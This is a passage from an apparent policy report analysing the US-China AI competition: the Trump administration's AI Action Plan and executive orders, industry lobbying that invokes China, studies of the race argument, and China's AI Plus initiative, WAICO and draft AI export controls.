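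The plan is more supportive of safety work than Vance's speech. Its three signatories acknowledge that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and they want the Pentagon's research agency to lead work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. They want the Commerce Department to work with companies to test whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or weapons. They also want every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and they want to enforce this rather than take people's word for it. The plan therefore keeps some safeguards despite the race with China, but they require little of AI developers.

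Kratsios and his colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was slow adoption in large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models. The Chinese government had taken a similar view in its plan of 2017. (China published its own plan, on the global governance of AI, in the same week.)

### Winning as market share

Sacks later gave the clearest definition of victory. Winning the AI race, he said, means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him. A technology stack is the layers of an AI system taken together: chips, data centres, models, applications and standards. The idea depends on the cost of switching:

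1. A foreign company builds a data centre with American chips, and its engineers write software for them.
2. The company adds American models and applications, so replacing the chips would now mean reworking everything that runs on them.
3. It buys from the same suppliers next time. Their income pays for better products, and their technical standards spread.

The plan therefore treats foreign sales as a goal in themselves. Biden's officials had put most of the world under chip quotas in the Diffusion Rule, because any country might pass computing power to China. Trump's officials called failing to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would push other countries towards America's rivals.

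The change also reflects different expectations about the technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that general AI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If no breakthrough will put one country permanently ahead, there is less reason to deny rivals chips and more reason to sell them. Sacks argued that even Chinese AI systems should preferably run on American chips, an argument that came up again when Trump let Nvidia sell stronger chips to China. But the Action Plan still describes denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security, and the administration never quite chose between selling chips and withholding them.

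Market share can be measured, unlike dominance, but it is not obvious whether to measure it in chips, cloud services or models. By early 2026, for example, a company in Brazil could run Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips in an American cloud, which would make it Nvidia's customer but a lost one for OpenAI. The United States was far ahead in chips, while Chinese developers led in downloads of open models.

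Buyers can also worry about depending on the United States. Vance warned governments against tying themselves to an authoritarian supplier, but a country that buys every layer of its AI technology from American companies is tied to a supplier as well. America's AI Action Plan gives buyers some reason to worry, because it calls for using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs" against allies that sell China what American companies may not.

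### What the administration carried out

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released. *AI Action Plan*, the administration's web page, lists their aims as promoting exports of the American AI stack, speeding up permits for data centres, and keeping "woke AI" out of the federal government. The export order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The selected groups get help from the State Department and from federal agencies that lend to, insure or invest in projects abroad. The Commerce Department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work.

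In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models that can propose hypotheses and help to run experiments. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Genesis applies AI to research in fields such as fusion and materials, and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It does not aim at general AI, as the project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had wanted would have done. The Action Plan had already recommended automated laboratories and said that adversaries had "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data.

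Congress has passed few laws on AI, so states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Three weeks later, America's AI Action Plan said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", but should steer federal money away from states with burdensome ones.

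Trump went further in December. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains Executive Order 14365, in which he describes the country as in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used indirect means:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
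- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- Two federal regulators had to consider national rules or policies that would override state ones.
- The president's advisers had to draft a bill replacing state laws with a national standard. It could not touch laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

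Trump wrote that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force developers to build in ideological bias, and that some apply beyond the state's borders. None of these complaints concerns China, and he used the race with China only to explain why he could not wait for Congress.

The order did not stop state legislation. California had already enacted a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and New York's governor signed a similar law within days of the order.

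### How companies used China

AI companies were making this argument long before Trump's plan. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that if they restricted American work on facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he was also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

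The best-known case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. It is hard to say how much the warning about China contributed to the veto.

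On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter by the company's head, Alexandr Wang, with a five-point plan. Scale had won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, and Kratsios, who went on to sign the Action Plan, had been one of its managing directors. Six weeks after the advertisement, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a race to superintelligence would provoke Chinese sabotage. The two positions are compatible, since he could favour competition in military AI and oppose a race to superintelligence, but the advertisement did not make that distinction.

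OpenAI's recommendations for the Action Plan, sent to the administration in March 2025, mentioned China more than 30 times, with at least one mention in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI cited the Chinese threat to argue for more data centres, wider government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. It also called the growing "patchwork" of state AI rules a danger to American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The introduction to the Action Plan, by contrast, does not name China.

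The same argument can support other policies. In its submission, Anthropic also appealed to American dominance and the Chinese threat, and asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly. Its head, Dario Amodei, has used the threat from China to argue for stricter chip controls, a heavy form of regulation that Nvidia opposes.

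Companies and investors then took the argument into the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future in August 2025, and it raised over $100 million. Its founders promised to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta set up two funds, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in other states. Less money went to the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group that supports AI regulation.

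### Three studies of the argument

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often voiced and senators often took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

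Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance security against preserving the American lead. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned them against "the Chinese model", meaning heavy state regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would spread the Communist Party's values.

Gupta and David Sacks both concluded that American rules should be light, but they held contradictory views of China. Gupta treated it as a country that regulates too much, while Sacks, reacting to DeepSeek's R1, assumed that it hardly regulates AI.

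Leach worked alone and reports themes and examples without counting how often each idea came up or who disagreed. She also set out to find understandings that served industry, so it is less surprising that she found them. Her witness figures are inconsistent, since she says in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry supplied ten of sixteen. Most importantly, the China theme seems to have mattered less than the theme of inevitability. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, dismissed a pause in AI development on the grounds that companies were in a "gold rush". Her study is good evidence of what senators heard and repeated in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats ran the committee, but it does not show that these ideas changed a law.

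Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that a lead in AI would last, and his colleagues have studied the use of China as an argument in lobbying. The study has yet to be published in full, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has summarised it. The researchers traced the argument through advertisements, company submissions, hearings, donations and officials' careers, and compared it with Chinese policy documents. They conclude that the industry has used the race to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, depending on the company. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told them of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

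The summary discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where the summary's author works as a journalist. The foundation concentrates on catastrophic risks, including those from AI, so it is on one side of this dispute. It also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy, CSET and RAND, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The quotations and donations are mostly public and easy to check, so that part of the study seems trustworthy. The causal claim is weaker, because after months of talk about China the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

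Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asked whether the argument succeeds on its own terms. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He identifies three assumptions behind it, and argues that all of them fail:

- **A lasting lead.** Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If a lead disappears within months, he argues, it is a poor reward for giving up safeguards.
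- **Costly rules.** He points to industries in which regulation did not slow companies down, and to Chinese companies that caught up under stricter rules than their American competitors.
- **A gain in security.** He expects faster, less regulated development to spread tools for cyber attacks and biological weapons to everyone, including America's adversaries, and eventually to produce systems that nobody controls.

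The title of his article alludes to mutual assured destruction. If each government cuts its rules because it expects the other to do the same, both end up less safe and neither gains an advantage. Abiri sees a milder version of this in Beijing, where regulators softened the 2023 rules but kept their controls on content. Samm Sacks offers one small piece of evidence that the effect crosses borders. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

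### The defenders' case

The administration's defenders say that the threat is real and that rules slow companies down. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it, and an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities called it an "AI arms race". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his Paris speech for rejecting European regulation that tries to prevent harm in advance. In a reaction to the plan collected by the American Presidency Project, the American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, commended Trump for countering China's growing influence.

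Companies that cited China in arguing against AI regulation were right that it was a serious competitor, as DeepSeek's R1 had just shown. But a company can cite a real threat to support a policy that does nothing about it. Looser copyright rules, for instance, might help OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, but even if they didn't, they would help it in disputes with American newspapers.

There is also good evidence that rules can raise companies' costs and delay their products. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. In the most relevant case for AI, the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it, a delay as long as many estimates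 of the entire American lead in AI.

However, Baidu could continue its research and keep training its models while it waited to release them, though it lost income and user feedback. The process also became quicker. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models cleared it within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to file. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during these years, so these rules did not prevent them from competing.

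Abiri's evidence that regulation can speed companies up is much weaker. He cites a British scheme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision and cut their approval time by 40%. But the regulator chose who could join, so the participants were probably better prepared than other firms. He also notes that American drug reviews became much faster after a 1992 law, but that law let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so the example is about staffing. His early evidence about AI rules includes a survey in which 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do most to help the market grow, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

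Nobody has measured what a law like SB 1047 would cost a frontier developer. The bill mostly concerned companies that could spend $100 million on training one model, so it would have put little burden on start-ups, except those that build on large open models and feared that developers would stop releasing them. The UK and EU provide no evidence of the cost either, because neither had a frontier developer of comparable size.

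Both sides cite the shrinking U.S. lead. Abiri infers that a few months' advantage matters little, while defenders infer that the United States must not lose a single month. (The benchmarks Abiri cites exaggerate the trend somewhat, because the gap on a test closes automatically once both models get nearly everything right.) Who is right depends on how much a few months matter. Amodei has more reason to worry about losing them, because he expects AI to transform military power soon, yet he wants the government to test powerful models. Krishnan thinks that general AI is not imminent, and the administration he advised defines winning as a share of the world market. Countries choose their suppliers over years, based on price, quality and trust, so a few weeks of testing before each release would hardly affect market share and might make some buyers more confident.

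The complaint about 50 different state laws is stronger. A company that sells software across the country saves money if it has one set of rules to follow, and a small company saves proportionally more. But this is an argument for a federal law, and in March 2025 OpenAI proposed replacing the state rules with a voluntary arrangement.

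## China's AI Plus initiative and whether China is racing for general AI

In August 2025, a month after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China's State Council issued a policy called AI Plus. Both governments wanted more organisations to use AI, and neither document mentioned general AI. But Trump's officials defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, while the State Council set targets for the spread of AI inside China. Outsiders disagree about whether Chinese leaders are still racing for general AI. The answer matters for American policy because the argument for the largest possible lead is strongest against a rival that is trying to build general AI first.

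### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

The Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, only its second on the subject after one in 2018. It holds study sessions about every six weeks. An expert gives a lecture, and Xi Jinping then tells officials what to do about the subject. Xinhua published the public account of the 2025 session as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

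Xi wanted China to be self-reliant in AI and to concentrate on applying it. He admitted that the country still lagged in some areas and told officials to focus on high-end chips and basic software, so that China would control the whole system its AI runs on. He saw China's strengths as plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a huge market for trying things out. He wanted companies to lead the research, with help from tax policy, government purchasing and universities.

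Some of the language was openly competitive. Xi spoke of seizing a critical moment to "win superiority in the field of AI". He also said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies.

Specialists in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* drew quite different conclusions from this summary. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that China saw the competition as one it could win through adoption, rather than as a race to general AI. Helen Toner of CSET noted that Xinhua's summary does not mention large language models, general AI or superintelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, made his name in computer vision. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read Xi's call for Chinese chips as a response to what leaders probably saw as an existential threat, and concluded that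 it was "game on for AI supremacy".

Loke and Triolo could both be right, since a government can want supremacy in AI without thinking that general AI is the way to get it. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that the summary has a whole paragraph on safety, which is unusual for such documents. But Xi named no particular risk, so he might have meant anything from political content to loss of control.

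### AI Plus and its targets

The name AI Plus follows that of Internet Plus, a 2015 policy that encouraged traditional industries to go online. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is an instruction to every ministry and province, dated 21 August 2025. It covers six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
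| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research; shared, high-quality data sets |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and operations; smart farm machinery; new companies built around AI |
| Consumption | AI assistants; connected cars; AI phones and computers; household robots |
| Daily life | AI tutors; help with medical diagnosis; care for old people and children; retraining |
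| Government | Automated paperwork; disaster warning; policing; control of the internet; pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source models; help for developing countries; a leading role for the United Nations |

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society. The 2030 target covers only agents and devices such as cars, phones, robots and watches, though some news reports took it to mean that AI would run 90% of the economy.

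The 70% target is also vague because the State Council did not define the rate. It could mean the share of people who own an AI device, the share of firms that use agents, or the share of new products with AI built in. Under the last definition, manufacturers could reach 70% by putting an assistant on every new phone, even if nobody worked differently.

The officials did not commit a sum of money either. They told the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, to coordinate the work and left ministries and provinces to fill in the details. The ministries' plan for manufacturing includes selecting 1,000 model enterprises, according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. In China, the central government often announces a direction, local governments compete to show results, and officials copy what works.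 This method spreads a technology quickly but also produces waste, because a mayor who wants to please Beijing may buy AI that no one needs.

Part of AI Plus concerns the technology itself. The State Council wants better chips, very large computing clusters, more efficient training and several lines of research into new model designs. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects, and companies to use stock options to keep skilled staff. But it tells researchers to let demand from factories and hospitals guide what they build. It also promises to steer investment towards areas that create jobs, and would like AI to take over dangerous work and jobs that employers cannot fill.

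By the government's count, China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). That is already above the 2017 plan's targets of 400 billion yuan for 2025 and 1 trillion for 2030. The comparison is rough because officials decide which companies count as "core", but it helps explain why the newer targets are for the use of AI rather than the size of the industry.

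### One line on general AI in the Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The government uses these plans to show officials, state banks and companies what it will support. As DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out, this was the first five-year plan since language models became popular and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips.

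MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted China's promise of "extraordinary measures" to support its bid for leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The full translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, renders the phrase as "unconventional measures" and shows that it has a narrower use. The planners apply it to weak points in the supply chain, where American controls have hurt most: chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list does not include AI models.

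The planners mention general AI in half a sentence. They encourage work on agents, robots and systems that handle images as well as text, while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate list of brain science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan's list of AI breakthroughs covers chips, software, model design and research on how models reach decisions, but not general AI.

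Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In April 2023, however, the Politburo had already told officials to attach importance to general AI, according to the official summary of its meeting, and that May the city of Beijing published measures to promote it.

*Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), defines the Chinese term "general AI" as systems with broad abilities across many fields, which the government wants for purposes such as raising factory productivity. The paper contrasts this with the American idea of a machine that rivals human thought.

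The lack of a numerical target for general AI is better evidence of Beijing's intentions than the choice of word. Chinese planners are precise when they know what they want. In the same plan, they ask for about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 mobile base stations of the latest type, but they set no date, budget or test of success for general AI. They ask only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a serious attempt at general AI would probably need.

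### China's proposals for governing AI

China began to set out the international side of its strategy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang warned there that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed creating a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's 13 points range from computing infrastructure and shared data to safety testing, energy use and help for poorer countries, and it gives the United Nations a central role.

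Xi raised the proposal in person on 1 November 2025, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that Trump did not attend. He said that WAICO could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Reuters noted that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

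The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. In a speech at that year's conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", the usual Chinese complaint about American export controls. He promised that over five years developing countries would get 5,000 training places, AI centres run with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries.

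These offers are useful but small compared with the cost of a single large data centre. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks WAICO is a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would keep its promise to respect other cultures. She notes that Taiwan, for example, is building its own language model from local data, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

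Xi was more specific about safety than he had been in his remarks to the Politburo, asking governments to keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, called this his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. She was unsure whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean. An essay in the party's leading theory journal a day earlier had suggested a wider idea of human control that included protecting human judgement from too much reliance on machines.

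Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, attributed the change to Chinese developers getting close to the frontier. While their models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as somebody else's problem. In November 2026, however, Xi again described AI as an engine of growth and called for its "broad application" in an address to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (Xi, 2026), without mentioning safety.

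### Open models as diplomacy

Chinese open-weight models are the most concrete thing the Chinese government can offer other countries, and the biggest release of 2026 came at a good time for it. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Xinhua (2026) presented it as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for less developed countries. The agency also claims that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total, though download counts are an unreliable measure of use.

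Schaefer sees a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology, especially while there are few cheap, open American alternatives. Her argument resembles the one David Sacks made for selling American chips abroad, except that the Chinese version starts with free models. In July 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that anyone may use commercially for free. Meituan trained it on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026), and Huawei and other chipmakers immediately confirmed that their hardware would run it. A foreign government that adopts such a model also has a reason to consider Chinese chips.

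Schaefer doubts this openness can last, because a company that gives away its best model has to fund the next one some other way, and because releasing increasingly capable systems that nobody can recall is dangerous. Xi nevertheless encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in July. His officials were already discussing limits by then. Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones (relayed in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*).

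### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

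The AI entries include chip designs, computing clusters, agents, software that detects AI-generated content, and even some technology for China's minority languages. The outright bans cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents for places such as military systems and critical infrastructure (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). For the strongest general models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, the source code, details of the design or its methods for training and running the model efficiently. The most detailed account, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), explains that a model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

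| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models |
| A place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures | Unclear, because the ministries named no ranking |

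The figure of 10^26 operations is the one that Biden's officials chose in 2023 and used again in the Diffusion Rule. The limit on parameters suits Chinese models better. Many of them are mixtures of experts, as DeepSeek's V3 is, so training them takes far less calculation than their size suggests. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

For V3, with 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24. If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, the total would have been 18 times higher. A test based only on training computation would therefore miss most of China's best models for some time. A developer might avoid a test based on parameters by stopping just short of 2 trillion. That would not be easy for Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters,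 according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The exemptions are generous. The rules exclude technology already made public through open weights or published papers, which gives developers a reason to release large models before the list becomes final. Exports involving open-source AI would get simplified procedures such as automatic licences. A company that installs a covered model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, but might get an automatic licence if it owns the servers. Foreigners who only use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not be affected, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

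A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must register first, even if the export is already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Registration applies when a Chinese company sells a technology abroad, licenses it, or passes it to a foreign owner. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents, had moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, officials could stop a sale like that as an unlicensed export, even if the company had moved to Singapore.

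The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure by criminals or terrorists, and to keep AI under human control. That fits the ban on agents for military systems, but not the rules for general models. Open-weight models are the easiest to misuse, yet the ministries exempt them or promise to license them automatically. The rules do more to protect unpublished work, such as training code, chip designs and whatever makes a Chinese model cheap to run. ChinaTalk quotes Xi in 2020 treating the protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security, so he may not see protecting this work and preventing misuse as separate aims.

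For most of the past decade the list mainly covered processing methods for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, in which China dominates the world market. The best-known exception was the addition of algorithms in 2020, when Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok. In this draft, officials treat Chinese AI as something foreigners want and China can withhold, whereas in 2017 the planners mostly listed what the country lacked. Officials have started to treat people as a resource to withhold too. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies needed official approval to travel abroad, and that officials chose them for their importance to national technology goals rather than by job title, according to Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026).

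In Washington the draft looked like a bargaining tool. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that it showed how fragile the trade truce was and that an American response was only a matter of time. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned that export control does not mean a ban in most cases. That is fair, but officials can still refuse licences during a dispute, as foreign buyers of Chinese rare earths have found.

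### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the idea that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. He finds little sign that the Chinese government has a project to build it, and fears that Americans who insist there is a race may start one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also doubts that general AI drives Chinese policy. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that a chip shortage and the government's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along "other axes of progress".

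Those who think China is racing for general AI can point first to its companies. Liang Wenfeng has said that general AI is DeepSeek's goal. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's main objective too, and in September he called it a step toward superintelligence. State investors also set up a 60-billion-yuan (about $8 billion) fund for AI companies in January 2025, in addition to the much larger fund for chips. Costigan argued after the Politburo session that Chinese policymakers seemed to tacitly support general AI, as long as it was economically useful and reasonably safe.

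Analysts who study the Five-Year Plan differ in a similar way. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes a government that treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and wants it used everywhere. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and that planners are betting heavily on it, amid considerable hype. But she includes robots and humanoids among their bets, so the large gamble she describes is not a race to build the largest model.

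Official wording alone cannot settle the argument. Trump's Action Plan does not mention general AI either, while American companies spend enormous sums on trying to build it. By that test neither government is racing. It is more useful to ask what a government would do if it thought general AI was close and wanted it first, and then to look for those actions:

| What a race for general AI would involve | What Beijing had done by late 2026 |
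|---|---|
| A date, a budget or a definition for general AI | Promised to explore "pathways"; set dates only for adoption |
| State money for very large training runs | Financed chips, start-ups and applications; companies paid for their own models |
| Chips pooled in one or two laboratories | Ordered feasibility studies of very large clusters; planned a national network to share computing power widely |
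| Use of the best chips available, whoever makes them | Pressed developers to use Chinese hardware |
| Secrecy about the best models and researchers | Restricted some travel and drafted licences, but still encouraged open release |

Spending is the easiest of these to compare. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, roughly $18 billion a year, and later said it would add more. Chan's figure of $650 billion for four American companies in 2026 averages about $160 billion each, nine times Alibaba's annual figure. The Chinese government could have made up some of the difference but has not.

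The size of training runs also suggests that China is not racing for general AI. The largest Chinese runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are of the same order as GPT-4's in 2023 and a fifth of the level that Grok-3 passed. But a country that cannot get enough chips will have small training runs whether or not it wants general AI, so the gap might show only that the American chip controls worked.

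Officials' choices are therefore better evidence. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes pressure from the leadership on Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware, which is slower and harder to program than Nvidia's. When Washington offered to let China buy the H200, Beijing turned it down. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two or three years would hardly have refused the best chips on offer, but one that expected a long competition, and saw dependence on an American supplier as the greater danger, might well have. Chinese leaders may want general AI but think it is a decade away, in which case building up a chip industry first is a sensible way to pursue it.

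None of this rules out a secret programme, but a large one would need several hundred thousand chips, and China makes few. Taking them from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would leave those companies visibly short of computing power, and the buildings and power lines would be hard to hide from satellites. A small secret project is quite plausible, but it would probably be well behind the American companies.

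The sceptics' case is weakest in that it describes only the present, and Chinese leaders could change course quickly. The Five-Year Plan provides for monitoring and scheduling computing power nationwide, so officials would know where the chips are, and they already decide which researchers may leave. Triolo's comments on the Politburo session suggest what might persuade them to act. He thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States meant to reach general AI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended.

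The feasibility studies for very large clusters should provide the clearest evidence of whether Beijing is racing for general AI. If the government builds such a cluster and rents it out to hospitals, car makers and dozens of AI companies, it will be expanding AI Plus. If it reserves several hundred thousand chips for one developer's training runs, buys foreign chips to fill the gaps and stops that developer from publishing its weights, those who say it is racing will have been right.

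## Selling and withholding Nvidia chips, 2025–2026

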